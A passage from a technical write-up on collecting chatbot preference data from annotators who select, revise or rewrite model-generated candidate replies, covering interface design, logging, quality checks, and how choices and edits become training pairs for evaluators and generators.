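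These checks catch bad replies more reliably than careless choices. An expert who reads a finished conversation can spot a dull or offensive reply, but can't tell whether the annotator rejected a better one. An annotator who always clicked the first fluent candidate could produce acceptable conversations but nearly worthless preference data. Detecting this requires a record of the candidates the annotator saw.

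### Whether the candidates save time

Lu and colleagues call the procedure efficient, but they don't report the time or cost per utterance, or compare it with writing unaided. A rough calculation shows what efficiency would require. Count the time to write a reply from scratch as 1, and suppose that revising takes half as long and selecting takes no time. The annotator also spends a time $r$ reading the candidates on every turn. With Diamante's proportions, the average time per turn is

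$$r + 0.41 \times 0.5 + 0.41 \times 1 = r + 0.615$$

The interface is therefore faster than unaided writing only if reading all seven candidates takes less than about 39% of the time needed to write one reply. That is plausible when the candidates are a sentence or two long and the hard part is thinking of something to say, but much less plausible for long answers. Even a slower interface could be worthwhile, because it also collects preferences that would otherwise need separate annotation.

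Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, has people both edit model-written replies and write replies by hand. *Command A* (2025) reports that for complex multilingual tasks, editing helps to increase the quantity of data, while writing by hand helps to produce high-quality data. This suggests that starting from a model's draft may lower the quality of the data, though these tasks are harder than casual chat.

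### Choosing the candidates

#### How many to show

Showing an annotator more candidates makes it more likely that one is usable, and the annotator then rejects more alternatives with each choice. But the annotator has to read them all. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built a platform on which experts in Islamic thought compared replies from three models. The researchers had considered including more models, but the replies were often long and reading more of them put too much strain on the experts.

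Diamante's figures give a rough idea of what a shorter list would lose. Suppose each candidate independently has the same chance $p$ of being usable. Since annotators used a candidate in 59% of cases, $1-(1-p)^7 = 0.59$, so $p$ is about 0.12. A list of three would then include a usable candidate in 32% of cases, and a list of two in 22%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because samples from one model overlap. In the hairball example, the seven candidates contain only about five different ideas.

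Two replies are enough if the developer only wants a comparison. Meta showed annotators two replies at each turn, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of openly released language models. These replies averaged 284 tokens, far longer than Diamante's.

#### How varied to make them

Near-identical candidates waste the annotator's time and produce arbitrary choices. Diamante relies on random sampling from one model for variety, whereas Meta took each pair from two models, which could differ in training data and method. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company Baichuan sampled from models of various sizes with various generation strategies, then typically used a reward model or a language-model judge to pick responses at clearly different levels of quality.

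This kind of filtering makes ranking easier, but it limits what the new data can correct. If an existing evaluator wrongly gives a good reply and a bad one the same score, a filter that selects pairs with different scores will tend not to show people that pair. Leaving a random share of candidates unfiltered would be sensible.

Developers also have reason to sample from the generator they intend to improve, because its candidates contain the faults that an evaluator will later have to recognise. Sencar and colleagues ensured this by including the one they planned to align among their three models.

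#### What order to put them in

Lu and colleagues don't say how the interface ordered the seven candidates. If it listed the most probable first and annotators tended to take the first acceptable reply, the evaluator would learn partly to prefer probable replies, the bias it is meant to correct. Shuffling the candidates prevents this by spreading the advantage of a high position evenly across them, even if annotators still don't read the whole list. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) describes a comparison of human and AI tutors that randomised both the order of the pairs and which dialogue appeared on the left.

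### Letting annotators edit

Diamante's annotators revised a candidate reply in 41% of cases. Without an editing option, they would have had to accept a flawed candidate or start again. Editing keeps what was good in the candidate and gives the generator a better reply to imitate. Several later projects have kept an editing step, though they differ in when editing happens and who does it.

Meta's annotators first picked the better of the two replies and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it by editing it directly or telling the model what to fix. This gave some prompts three ranked replies, with the edited reply first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta repeated the process over six rounds with newer models, and made the prompts more complex as the models improved. It doesn't report what share of the prompts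 received an edit.

The advantage of this order over Diamante's is that Meta's annotators stated which reply they preferred before they changed anything, whereas a Diamante annotator who revises a candidate shows a preference for it only by clicking it. But Meta's order requires an extra question on every turn.

Cohere's annotators rated two replies and improved the better one only if the ratings differed and the better reply was rated below the top mark. This rule saves annotators from editing excellent replies, but it also leaves two bad replies unimproved when their ratings tie. Diamante's rewrite option lets annotators write a good reply in those cases. Baichuan's annotators had to modify the best reply whenever it fell below a set standard.

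#### When edits make replies worse

All of these projects depend on the edit improving the reply. The best evidence that it may not comes from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each reply, and the team kept the three assessments that agreed most. Editors from a different pool then revised the reply to address the feedback and summarized their changes. The team didn't send editors the replies that most annotators had found perfectly helpful, which left nothing to improve, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. The dataset contains 14,461 edited replies.

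In the early stages, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of the disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who admits to a serious problem has to fix it, while a feedback writer only has to point it out.

The team then collected proper versions of these edits, which left 3,274 replies with both a bad edit and a good one. The bad edits shortened replies by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. The researchers note that deleting text is easier than writing it. Lengths varied too widely for this difference to identify a single bad edit, but it may reveal a pattern in one person's work.

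Diamante's annotators faced a similar temptation, since the person who judged the candidates also had to do any rewriting. They selected only 18% of the replies overall, far fewer than they would have if most had wanted to avoid work. But an average over 147 people can hide a few who selected nearly everything.

A developer can limit the problem by setting bounds on how much editors change. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts edited by experts, recommended changing 20–40% of each reply. Editors could skip a reply that needed no changes or too many, and two lead editors helped check every submission. Editors earned an average of \$20 an hour, which gives them less reason to rush than being paid per reply.

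Another option is to test whether people prefer the edit. For *AttuneBench*, participants saw two replies to their own message and wrote an ideal version, borrowing from either but not copying either word for word. They then compared all three. This adds work at every turn, so it makes more sense as a check on a sample than as a requirement for 98,115 utterances.

#### Showing a score during editing

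An interface could also guide the editor with a model's score. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *REAM#* when collecting reference replies, the human-approved examples that automatic metrics compare with a chatbot's output. Their model predicted how closely a metric using the collected references would match human judgment. An annotator kept a relevant reply if adding it raised this score, and otherwise edited the reply and checked again. Six annotators worked on 30 queries, and the half who saw the scores produced more reliable sets of references.

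The test was small, and its purpose differed from Diamante's. When the aim is to find out what people prefer, showing them an evaluator's score is a poor way to help, because they might just follow it. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two actions by an AI agent and submitted their preference before the interface showed them an AI-written summary of the information in each. This is safer because the summary can't influence the initial preference.

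#### What developers have disclosed since

Developers publish varying amounts of detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion to NVIDIA's set of edits, reports over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five judging each sample. Meta now discloses less than it did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, contrasts the several cleaning steps described for Llama 3 with the Llama 4 model card's vague mention of classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta still asks annotators to edit replies.

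### Continuing from the chosen reply

In Diamante, the submitted reply becomes part of the context for the next set of candidates, so one session yields a complete conversation as well as about a dozen choices. A good reply therefore has to let the conversation continue. Meta and Cohere also collected judgments over several turns. HelpSteer3 instead took prompts from existing chat logs, had models regenerate the earlier replies, and asked annotators to judge only the last reply. This makes it easy to give several annotators the same context, which Diamante can't do because each conversation develops differently.

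Every context in Diamante consists of text that a person selected, corrected or wrote, but a chatbot in use has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. A developer could address this mismatch by occasionally continuing from an unedited candidate and asking the annotator to recover from it.

### What to record

The hairball example shows why the final text isn't enough. Unless the interface records which candidate the annotator clicked, nobody can be sure which one the annotator preferred enough to revise. A useful log for each turn would contain:

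- all the candidates, in the order displayed
- each candidate the annotator clicked, and the text submitted
- the time from display to the first click, and from that click to submission
- the version of the generator and its sampling settings
- the annotator's identifier and the turn number

Separating the two times distinguishes reading from editing. When the timer starts also affects what it measures. In *WordInferBench* (2026), a study of document editing, the timer starts when the annotator clicks a button that opens Microsoft Word, so the recorded time includes the time Word takes to open.

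Information that isn't recorded during annotation is hard to reconstruct later. HelpSteer3's interface didn't record which pieces of feedback an editor had used, so Wang and colleagues asked a language model to infer this from the editor's summary of changes. Sencar and colleagues left 303 prompts out of their preference data because the experts had written alternative replies without marking the models' replies as unacceptable. They also counted lightly edited model replies as human-written, so their published figures don't show how often experts started from a model's draft.

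Their logs still produced 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of annotation, but the benefit of these pairs was uncertain. In blind comparisons, the team's senior experts preferred a model trained on the curated replies to a baseline in 51.3% of judgments and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs gave a smaller lead, 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant. The new pairs made up under 3% of the preference data in that training run, so this is a weak test of how much such logs can help.

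### Recognising poor work in the logs

Shuffling the candidates makes it easy to detect an annotator who always clicks the first one. Without shuffling, a conscientious annotator could have the same record because the interface put the best candidates first. The average Diamante annotator produced about 667 utterances and would have started about 390 of them from a candidate. If position made no difference, the first of seven places would receive about 56 of those clicks, with a standard deviation of about 7. Someone with 150 first-place clicks is not choosing on quality alone. Most people may favour the top of a list a little, so it is fairest to compare an annotator's count with other annotators' counts as well as with 56.

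Rushing is another sign of careless work. *PrivacyAlign* tracked annotation time and removed clearly rushed cases. It also manually reviewed annotators with many flagged answers and, if the review confirmed poor work, discarded everything that person had submitted. Filtering can remove a substantial share of the data, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which dropped 151 of 972 judgments (about 16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

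A high rate of unedited selections is worth checking, but it doesn't prove that annotators were careless. Sencar and colleagues' three teams adopted model replies word for word in 0.2%, 47.3% and 9.5% of cases. A language model rated the finished replies for general quality, and the teams averaged 4.90, 3.87 and 3.91 out of 5, respectively. The team that copied least scored highest, but the other two scored almost the same even though one copied five times as often as the other.

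Disagreement with other annotators is harder to interpret. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preferences usually have no true label to check against, and that the trained model's performance reveals little about any one annotator. In the tutoring study, on one set of 30 dialogue pairs, one annotator judged the AI better at guiding the student 27 times and another only 12 times. Strict removal is risky because such a gap could reflect either carelessness or a real difference of opinion about teaching. In a Diamante-style interface, the developer would first need to show some of the same contexts to several annotators to measure agreement. Showing a few of them to the same person twice would help distinguish unusual taste from random clicking.

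Annotators' choices can also change over time because the models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches for an earlier model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of nearly tied pairs rose dramatically. The models had improved, so both replies were often good. Similarly, a rising rate of selections could mean that annotators are tired or that the candidates are better, which is why the log needs to include the generator's version. If the generator hasn't changed and selections rise towards the end of each conversation, fatigue is the more likely explanation. Lu and colleagues observe that annotators find it difficult to keep producing engaging replies round after round.

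## Turning choices and edits into preference pairs

The preference loss needs pairs of replies to the same context, but a turn in Diamante's logs contains one submitted reply and seven candidates. Lu and colleagues get from one to the other with a single rule. The annotator's final reply ranks above any candidate on the screen, and both rank above a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. With $r_H$ for the human's final reply, $r_M$ for a model candidate and $r_R$ for the random reply, the ranking is

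$$r_H \succ r_M \succ r_R$$

Each training example contains one reply of each kind, so it yields three preference pairs. Lu and colleagues draw a new candidate and a new random reply in every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. When an annotator has selected one of the seven candidates as the final reply, the researchers draw again if they get that one.

### The pairs that each act supports

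Diamante applies this rule in the same way whether the annotator selected, revised or rewrote, but each action supports different pairs. In the hairball example, one of the seven candidates is "If he eats hairballs, you can give him some hairball remedies." Submitting it unchanged would show that the annotator preferred it to the other six. The actual final reply was "You can give him some hairball remedies. It's not a big problem." If the annotator produced this by editing that candidate, they preferred the reply to the candidate, and probably preferred the candidate to the other six. If they typed the reply from scratch, they preferred it to all seven candidates, but there would be no evidence of how they ranked the seven.

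| What the annotator did | Pairs that Diamante can draw | Further pairs that the act supports |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the candidate | It beats each of the other 6 | None |
| Revised the candidate | The final reply beats each of the 7 | The clicked candidate beats each of the other 6 |
| Rewrote | The final reply beats each of the 7 | None |

Diamante leaves the pairs in the last column unused. Annotators revised a candidate for 41% of the training set's 83,765 utterances, which gives roughly 206,000 unused pairs. These pairs are available only if the interface recorded the clicks. They are also less certain than the others because, although Lu and colleagues asked annotators to choose the candidate they preferred and then revise it, someone in a hurry may click whichever one needs the least typing. A developer could include these pairs with a lower weight. Meta avoids this doubt for Llama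 3 by having annotators choose first and edit afterwards.

The random reply has a different purpose, which is to teach the evaluator whether a reply fits the context. Lu and colleagues say only that a candidate beats it "in most cases", since a reply like "me too" can fit almost anywhere. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained one evaluator on Reddit threads to prefer the real reply to a random one, and it did so 84% of the time on new threads. When both replies were real, it picked the one with more upvotes or follow-up comments only 52–56% of the time. Training with random replies therefore teaches an evaluator very little about which fitting reply people like.

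### Comparing with one candidate or with all of them

Lu and colleagues train for five epochs and draw one of the seven candidates each time. The expected number of different candidates that an utterance meets is

$$7\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^5\right) \approx 3.8$$

When an annotator selects a response, it has only six rivals, and on average about 3.6 of them are paired with it for training. About 40% of the comparisons that the annotator's choice supports are therefore never used.

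The alternative is to use the whole set at once. Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, gives the probability that a person picks reply $r$ from a set of options $C$:

$$P(r \mid c, C) = \frac{e^{s(c,r)}}{\sum_{r' \in C} e^{s(c,r')}}$$

The probability of choosing a reply is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the options. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice.

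Suppose an annotator selects a candidate that scores 2.0, while one rival scores 1.5 and the other five score 0. The chosen candidate's probability is $e^{2}/(e^{2} + e^{1.5} + 5) \approx 0.44$. Training pushes each rival's score down in proportion to its probability, which is 0.27 for the close rival and 0.06 for each of the others. The whole-set loss therefore pushes the close rival down hardest in every epoch. If training instead draws one rival at random per epoch, there is a 40% chance that the close rival never appears in five epochs.

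Drawing one candidate doesn't bias the scores if Luce's rule is right. For two candidates $a$ and $b$ from the same set, the probability that the annotator picks $a$ and training then draws $b$ is proportional to $e^{s(c,a)}$. The probability of the reverse is proportional to $e^{s(c,b)}$, with the same constant. The ratio of these probabilities equals the odds that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for the pair. Diamante's method does lose information by leaving out the other comparisons, but it needs only three scores per example, where the whole set and a random reply would need up to nine. Lu and colleagues don't compare the two methods, so the effect of the lost comparisons in practice is unknown.

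Luce's rule has a weakness when candidates are similar. Two of the seven hairball candidates recommend a remedy. An annotator who wants to recommend one must pick between them, and the rule treats the other as rejected, just like the five replies that don't recommend a remedy. Over many turns, this trains the evaluator to give small differences in wording as much weight as the decision to recommend a remedy. The pairwise version has the same problem whenever it samples the near-duplicate as the rejected reply. A developer can remove near-duplicates of the chosen reply from the rejected set before training.

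### Edits as choices from a set of options

Luce's rule describes a selection well because the options are on the screen. An edit is harder to describe as a choice, since the final reply didn't exist until the annotator wrote it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to interpret such behaviour. They designed it for robots that learn what people want from corrections, instructions or a press of the off switch. In each case they assume that the person chose from a set of options, often without seeing them listed, and that the choice was approximately rational:

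$$P(r \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta u(r)}}{\sum_{r' \in C} e^{\beta u(r')}}$$

Here $u$ is the reward the person cares about, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. Choices are random at $\beta = 0$, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. This is Luce's rule with $\beta u$ as the score. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution with maximum entropy, and so the fewest extra assumptions, for someone who achieves a given average reward without always finding the optimum.

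To apply the rule, a developer must specify the options and what behaviour each would lead to. In dialogue the second part is trivial, because each option is a reply. The first part allows more than one answer. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved version of a robot's movement as a choice between two options, the original and the improvement. A Diamante revision then combines two choices. The annotator first picks candidate $r_K$ from the seven and then prefers the final reply to it:

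$$P(\text{revision}) = \frac{e^{s(c,r_K)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} e^{s(c,r_i)}} \times \sigma\big(s(c,r_H) - s(c,r_K)\big)$$

This expression uses the annotator's click, which Diamante leaves out. It also does not require the annotator to have compared the final reply directly with the six other candidates.

The final reply can also be interpreted more broadly as a demonstration, which Jeon and colleagues treat as a choice from everything the person could have done. The generation loss fits this interpretation. If a reply's score is the logarithm of its probability, Luce's rule over all possible replies returns that probability, because the probabilities add up to one. Diamante therefore uses the same text twice, as the winner over every possible reply in the generation loss and over particular replies in the preference loss. The first use gets more information from each reply, but it depends on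 a set of options that nobody observed, and an annotator who writes a reply has not considered and rejected every other possible one.

Whether an annotator selects, revises or rewrites is also evidence about the candidates. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. In their example, someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, so they presumably thought a correction wouldn't be enough. Similarly, an annotator who rewrites has decided that no candidate was worth revising, while one who selects a reply has decided that editing it wasn't worth the effort. The best candidate was probably worse when the annotator rewrote than when they selected. Diamante's ranking rule doesn't use this difference, although it could help compare candidates across contexts, which pairs within one context can't do. The inference also depends on effort, because a tired annotator may select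 a reply they would have revised an hour earlier.

An edit may not reflect a judgment of quality. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, point out that a change after a user's feedback may reflect a new topic, a factual correction or a failed attempt at a fix, so they average over many sessions to estimate what a user wants. Diamante's annotators play both speakers, so they may change a reply to suit the story they have in mind. For example, an annotator who has decided that the second speaker owns no pets might change "My cat eats hairballs, too", even though it is a good reply in general.

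### Candidates that the annotator never read

All of these formulas assume that the developer knows which options the annotator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, one of which has flashy packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only that pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

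Suppose an annotator shown seven candidates reads the first three, finds one acceptable and clicks it. Diamante treats all the others as rejected, so if the sixth was the best, the evaluator learns to score it below a worse reply.

Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones and by whether the person could have chosen the best option. They tested five classes in simulated worlds where a robot crosses a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options, and the robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. They measured regret, or how much worse the robot then performed than if it had assumed the right set.

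| How the assumed set was wrong | Best option available to the person | Best option missing from the person's set |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some real options | 0.04 | – |
| Included extra options | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Did both | −0.001 | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. But a few in the worst class did great harm, with regret of up to 24.7. This happens when the person picks the least bad of several poor options, and the robot assumes they chose from a set in which every other option is better. The robot then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

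If an annotator skips candidates, Diamante falls in the middle row, which is fairly mild. It falls in the bottom row if the developer also loses some of the candidates the annotator did read, for instance by storing only a sample of the seven. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger assumed set, which for Diamante means keeping all the candidates. They tested 24 random cases per class with a simulated person who made no mistakes, so their results show which kinds of error to worry about but not how large the effect would be in dialogue.

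A more cautious method counts only the candidates displayed above the clicked one as rejected, since an annotator who reads down the list must have passed them. If clicks are spread evenly over the seven positions, an average of three of the six unclicked candidates count as rejected. The click times in the log can be used to judge when this caution is necessary, since an annotator who clicks after one second has not read all seven replies.

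### Detecting human writing instead of quality

The main problem with Diamante's pairs is that the preferred and rejected replies usually differ in who wrote them. Annotators revised or rewrote 82% of the utterances, so the preferred text in those cases is at least partly human, while the rejected text comes from PLATO-XL. The 82% may include openings, which have no candidates, but without them the share would still be about 81%. An evaluator can therefore score well by recognising human writing, which may be of little use in deployment, where the model writes all the candidates.

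Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, call this problem heterogeneity. They studied evaluators that learn from demonstrations, where GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies and a smaller model wrote the rejected ones. An evaluator trained on such pairs may score replies by whether they contain verbs or formatting typical of GPT-4 instead of by their quality.

One of Diamante's three pairs, which ranks a model's candidate above a random reply, discourages the shortcut. The random reply comes from the dataset, so an annotator submitted it and usually wrote at least part of it. This pair therefore mostly ranks model text above human text, and an evaluator that responded only to human writing would get it wrong. But an evaluator can still satisfy all three pairs by checking which replies fit the context and then favouring those that also look human.

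#### How much the shortcut matters

An evaluator can be good at recognising human writing but poor at recognising good replies. Gao and colleagues trained a second evaluator to prefer real Reddit replies to random ones and to replies generated by the model DialoGPT. It told human replies from generated ones with 88% accuracy, but when given two human replies, it picked the one that drew more reactions only 52–56% of the time, no better than the evaluator trained on random replies alone.

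However, the same skill helped to choose between machine replies. Five people judged each of about 1,000 pairs of machine replies. Evaluators trained on Reddit reactions predicted their preferences with 63% accuracy, which rose to 79% when Gao and colleagues multiplied the scores by an estimate of how human each reply looked. DialoGPT was a weak model by today's standards, and replies that looked machine-made were often bad. As generators improve, the remaining signs of machine writing are more likely to be stylistic, so how human a reply looks should become a less useful guide to its quality.

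*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained an evaluator to tell replies by GPT-5.1, which served as demonstrations, from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. It trained one version for adult readers and one for children. Given one reply from each source, the adult version ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time and the children's version 91%. The evaluator was then used to pick the best of 16 replies from the smaller model alone. Another language model preferred the pick to a random candidate in 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

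Wiliński and colleagues note that the 16 candidates were often similar, which may explain part of the drop. Their evaluator also used only eight features of each reply, such as length, topic and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Diamante's evaluator processes the full text, so it can use many more stylistic clues.

Diamante's ranking test can't show whether the evaluator learned to judge quality or only to recognise human writing. Lu and colleagues had the evaluator rank the annotator's reply among the seven displayed candidates, and it put that reply first 54.4% of the time. The test replies have the same mixture of human and model text as the training data. An evaluator that recognised human writing perfectly, and guessed whenever the annotator had selected a candidate unchanged, would score about 84%. The lower score rules out perfect recognition, but an evaluator that recognised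 human writing imperfectly and couldn't judge quality could also reach 54.4%. The problem is worse in the paper's experiment with another dataset, DuSinc, because PLATO-XL generated the rejected replies afterwards and no annotator chose between replies.

#### Tests and remedies

The simplest test is to score only the turns where the annotator selected a candidate unchanged, so that both sides of every pair come from PLATO-XL. Selections make up 19% of the 7,184 test utterances, or about 1,365 turns and over 8,000 pairs. An evaluator that only recognises human writing would rank the selected candidate first about one time in seven, by chance. A score below 54.4% wouldn't prove that the evaluator relies on this shortcut, because annotators may select most often when several candidates are good and the choice is close. It is more useful to compare the score with chance and with how often a second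 annotator makes the same selection.

If the log includes the clicks annotators made before editing, those clicks would add nearly 2,900 test turns of the same kind. A developer can also test the evaluator on pairs in which people wrote or edited both replies, such as the good and bad edits of the same reply in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. An evaluator that has learned only to favour human text should do little better than chance on these pairs.

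Another test is to train a separate classifier to distinguish annotators' text from PLATO-XL's without seeing the context. If the classifier's scores correlate strongly with the evaluator's among PLATO-XL's candidates, the evaluator is probably relying on style.

If the tests reveal a problem, the first remedy is to give selection pairs more weight and add the unused pairs from revisions. Another remedy, from Sun and van der Schaar, is to generate both replies in each pair with closely related models. They fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then treated its replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The evaluator trained on these pairs picked replies that public reward models scored higher than the picks of evaluators trained directly on the demonstrations. It also roughly matched an evaluator trained on ordinary preference data. When GPT-4 compared these two evaluators'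 picks, the one trained on generated pairs won 42% and lost 23% of comparisons on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness.

For Diamante, this would mean pairing PLATO-XL's replies after fine-tuning with its replies from before. But this assumes that fine-tuning improved the average reply, and it discards what each annotator preferred on each turn. These pairs are best used alongside the annotators' choices.

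### Learning from edits by imitation and by preference

When a person edits a model's reply, a developer can train the generator to imitate the edited text or to prefer it to the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses when each method works better. The users it considers edit a writing assistant's drafts because they need the result. Each record contains the context, the model's reply $y$ and the user's version $y'$. The aim is a generator whose replies need as little editing as possible.

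#### From edits to the Bradley-Terry model

Treating an edit as a preference pair raises a difficulty. In ordinary preference data both replies come from a model, and a person then picks one. Here the user writes the winner. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model still applies if users satisfy what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid c, y)}{q(y \mid c, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid c)}{\pi^*(y \mid c)}$$

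Here $q(y' \mid c, y)$ is the probability that a user who sees $y$ turns it into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal generator. If the ideal generator is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, then users turn $y$ into $y'$ three times as often as they turn $y'$ into $y$.

The derivation starts from the fact that a record containing these two texts can arise in two ways. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, the probability that $y'$ is the preferred text is the share of the first case:

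$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_0(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_0(y')\, q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, \pi^*(y')}{\pi_0(y)\, \pi^*(y') + \pi_0(y')\, \pi^*(y)}$$

The second step uses the balance equation, and the context is left out for brevity. Misra and colleagues define the ideal generator as the one that best trades a low editing cost against staying close to the original model. That generator has the form $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{-\text{cost}(y)/\beta}$, where the cost is the expected amount of editing and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the original. Substituting this makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

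$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{cost}(y) - \text{cost}(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a score that rises as the need for editing falls.

Real editors probably violate the balance equation in at least two ways. First, deleting text is easier than writing it, as NVIDIA's bad edits showed, so people shorten long replies more often than they lengthen short ones, even when the two are equally good. Under the equation, this difference counts as a difference in quality, so an evaluator would learn to favour short replies. Second, the ideal generator stays close to the original model, so the equation implies that users rarely turn a reply into one that the original model would be far less likely to write. Human edits may well do that, which would explain why an evaluator can recognise them.

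#### Why imitation and preference learning fail differently

A model trained by imitation learns to write what users wrote, so its quality depends on how good the edited text is. Misra and colleagues assume that a user turns any reply they see into the best possible one with probability at least $\gamma$. They prove that the gap between edited replies and the ideal is then at most $1 - \gamma$ times the gap between the model's own replies and the ideal. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, at most 70% of the original gap remains. More data of the same kind doesn't close the remaining gap, because even a perfect imitator would reproduce the flaws that users left in their edits.

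Preference learning uses only the direction of each edit, so even a small improvement is useful evidence. In the corresponding theorem, no gap remains if the balance equation holds and there is enough data. How much data is needed depends on how well the recorded pairs cover the replies a trained generator might produce. If they cover these replies poorly, preference learning can need far more data than imitation.

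Misra and colleagues also analyse a third method, which predicts the editing cost and uses it for reinforcement learning. They didn't test it because it was difficult to implement.

#### The experiment with strong and weak users

The experiments cover summarization and email writing. The generator was Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and another language model, Qwen 3 (32 billion), simulated the user. Each type of source article had a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer style. A strong user edited the reply to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user satisfied only some of it each time.

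Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits for summarization and 10,000 for email from each type of user. They used DPO for preference learning and tested every generator with a strong user on 200 requests. The table gives the mean edit distance, which is the number of changes relative to the length of the reply. Lower is better, and the distance can exceed 1 when a reply is heavily rewritten.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
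|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation only | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference only | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped a good deal with summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference learning did better than imitation on both tasks when the edits came from weak users.

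Preference learning made summaries worse than no training when the edits came from strong users. One likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between the two replies' probabilities, so training can make both less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. Adding an imitation loss prevents this by keeping the edited text probable, and it reduced the edit distance from 1.08 to 0.21. Misra and colleagues report that generators trained with DPO, with or without imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off this repetition before scoring.

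Wiliński and colleagues found a similar pattern without human or simulated editors. They used DPO to train a small model to prefer GPT-5.1's replies to its own. DPO alone didn't improve the model, which won 46.9% of comparisons with its original version. When the model was first trained to imitate GPT-5.1, DPO raised its win rate from 79.0% to 82.0%. Preference learning on edited or demonstrated text seems to need imitation training before or alongside it. This failure is less likely in Diamante, because its preference loss acts on a separate score and not on the probabilities of the replies.

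On email, combining the losses did no better than preference learning alone. The two tied when trained on a strong user's edits. With a weak user's edits, the combined loss did worse, scoring 0.49, about the same as no training, while preference learning scored 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect the weight on the imitation loss was the problem. They chose it by how well the generator predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing its own replies will need. A weak user's held-out edits are also incomplete, so choosing the weight this way could set it too high.

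The system in the last row of the table keeps all three trained generators and gradually shifts towards whichever one users edit least, which avoids committing to one method. Its average was never more than about 0.08 behind the best method in any column, whereas the combined losses fell 0.15 behind on email with a weak user's edits. The drawback is that some of the 200 requests went to the weaker generators.

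The main pattern held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user during testing, which makes it less likely that the generators had merely learned Qwen's style. Combining the losses now did better on email with a strong user's edits (0.24 against 0.30) but still did worse with a weak user's edits (0.40 against 0.30).

The users in these experiments were simulated. They worked from an explicit list, never got tired and had no reason to delete a sentence instead of fixing it. Diamante's annotators are probably closer to strong users, because they had to submit a reply good enough to continue the conversation, and that favours using both signals. In the email results, a good fit to held-out edits didn't guarantee that users would have less to change, which is a reason to set the balance between the two signals by testing the generator's own replies.

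## Training generation and evaluation with one loss

Each turn in Diamante's training data supplies four pieces of text: the context $c$, the annotator's final reply $r_H$, one of PLATO-XL's candidates $r_M$, and a reply $r_R$ drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. Lu and colleagues train the model on all four together by minimising one sum:

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + L_{\text{pref}}, \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = -\log p(r_H \mid c)$$

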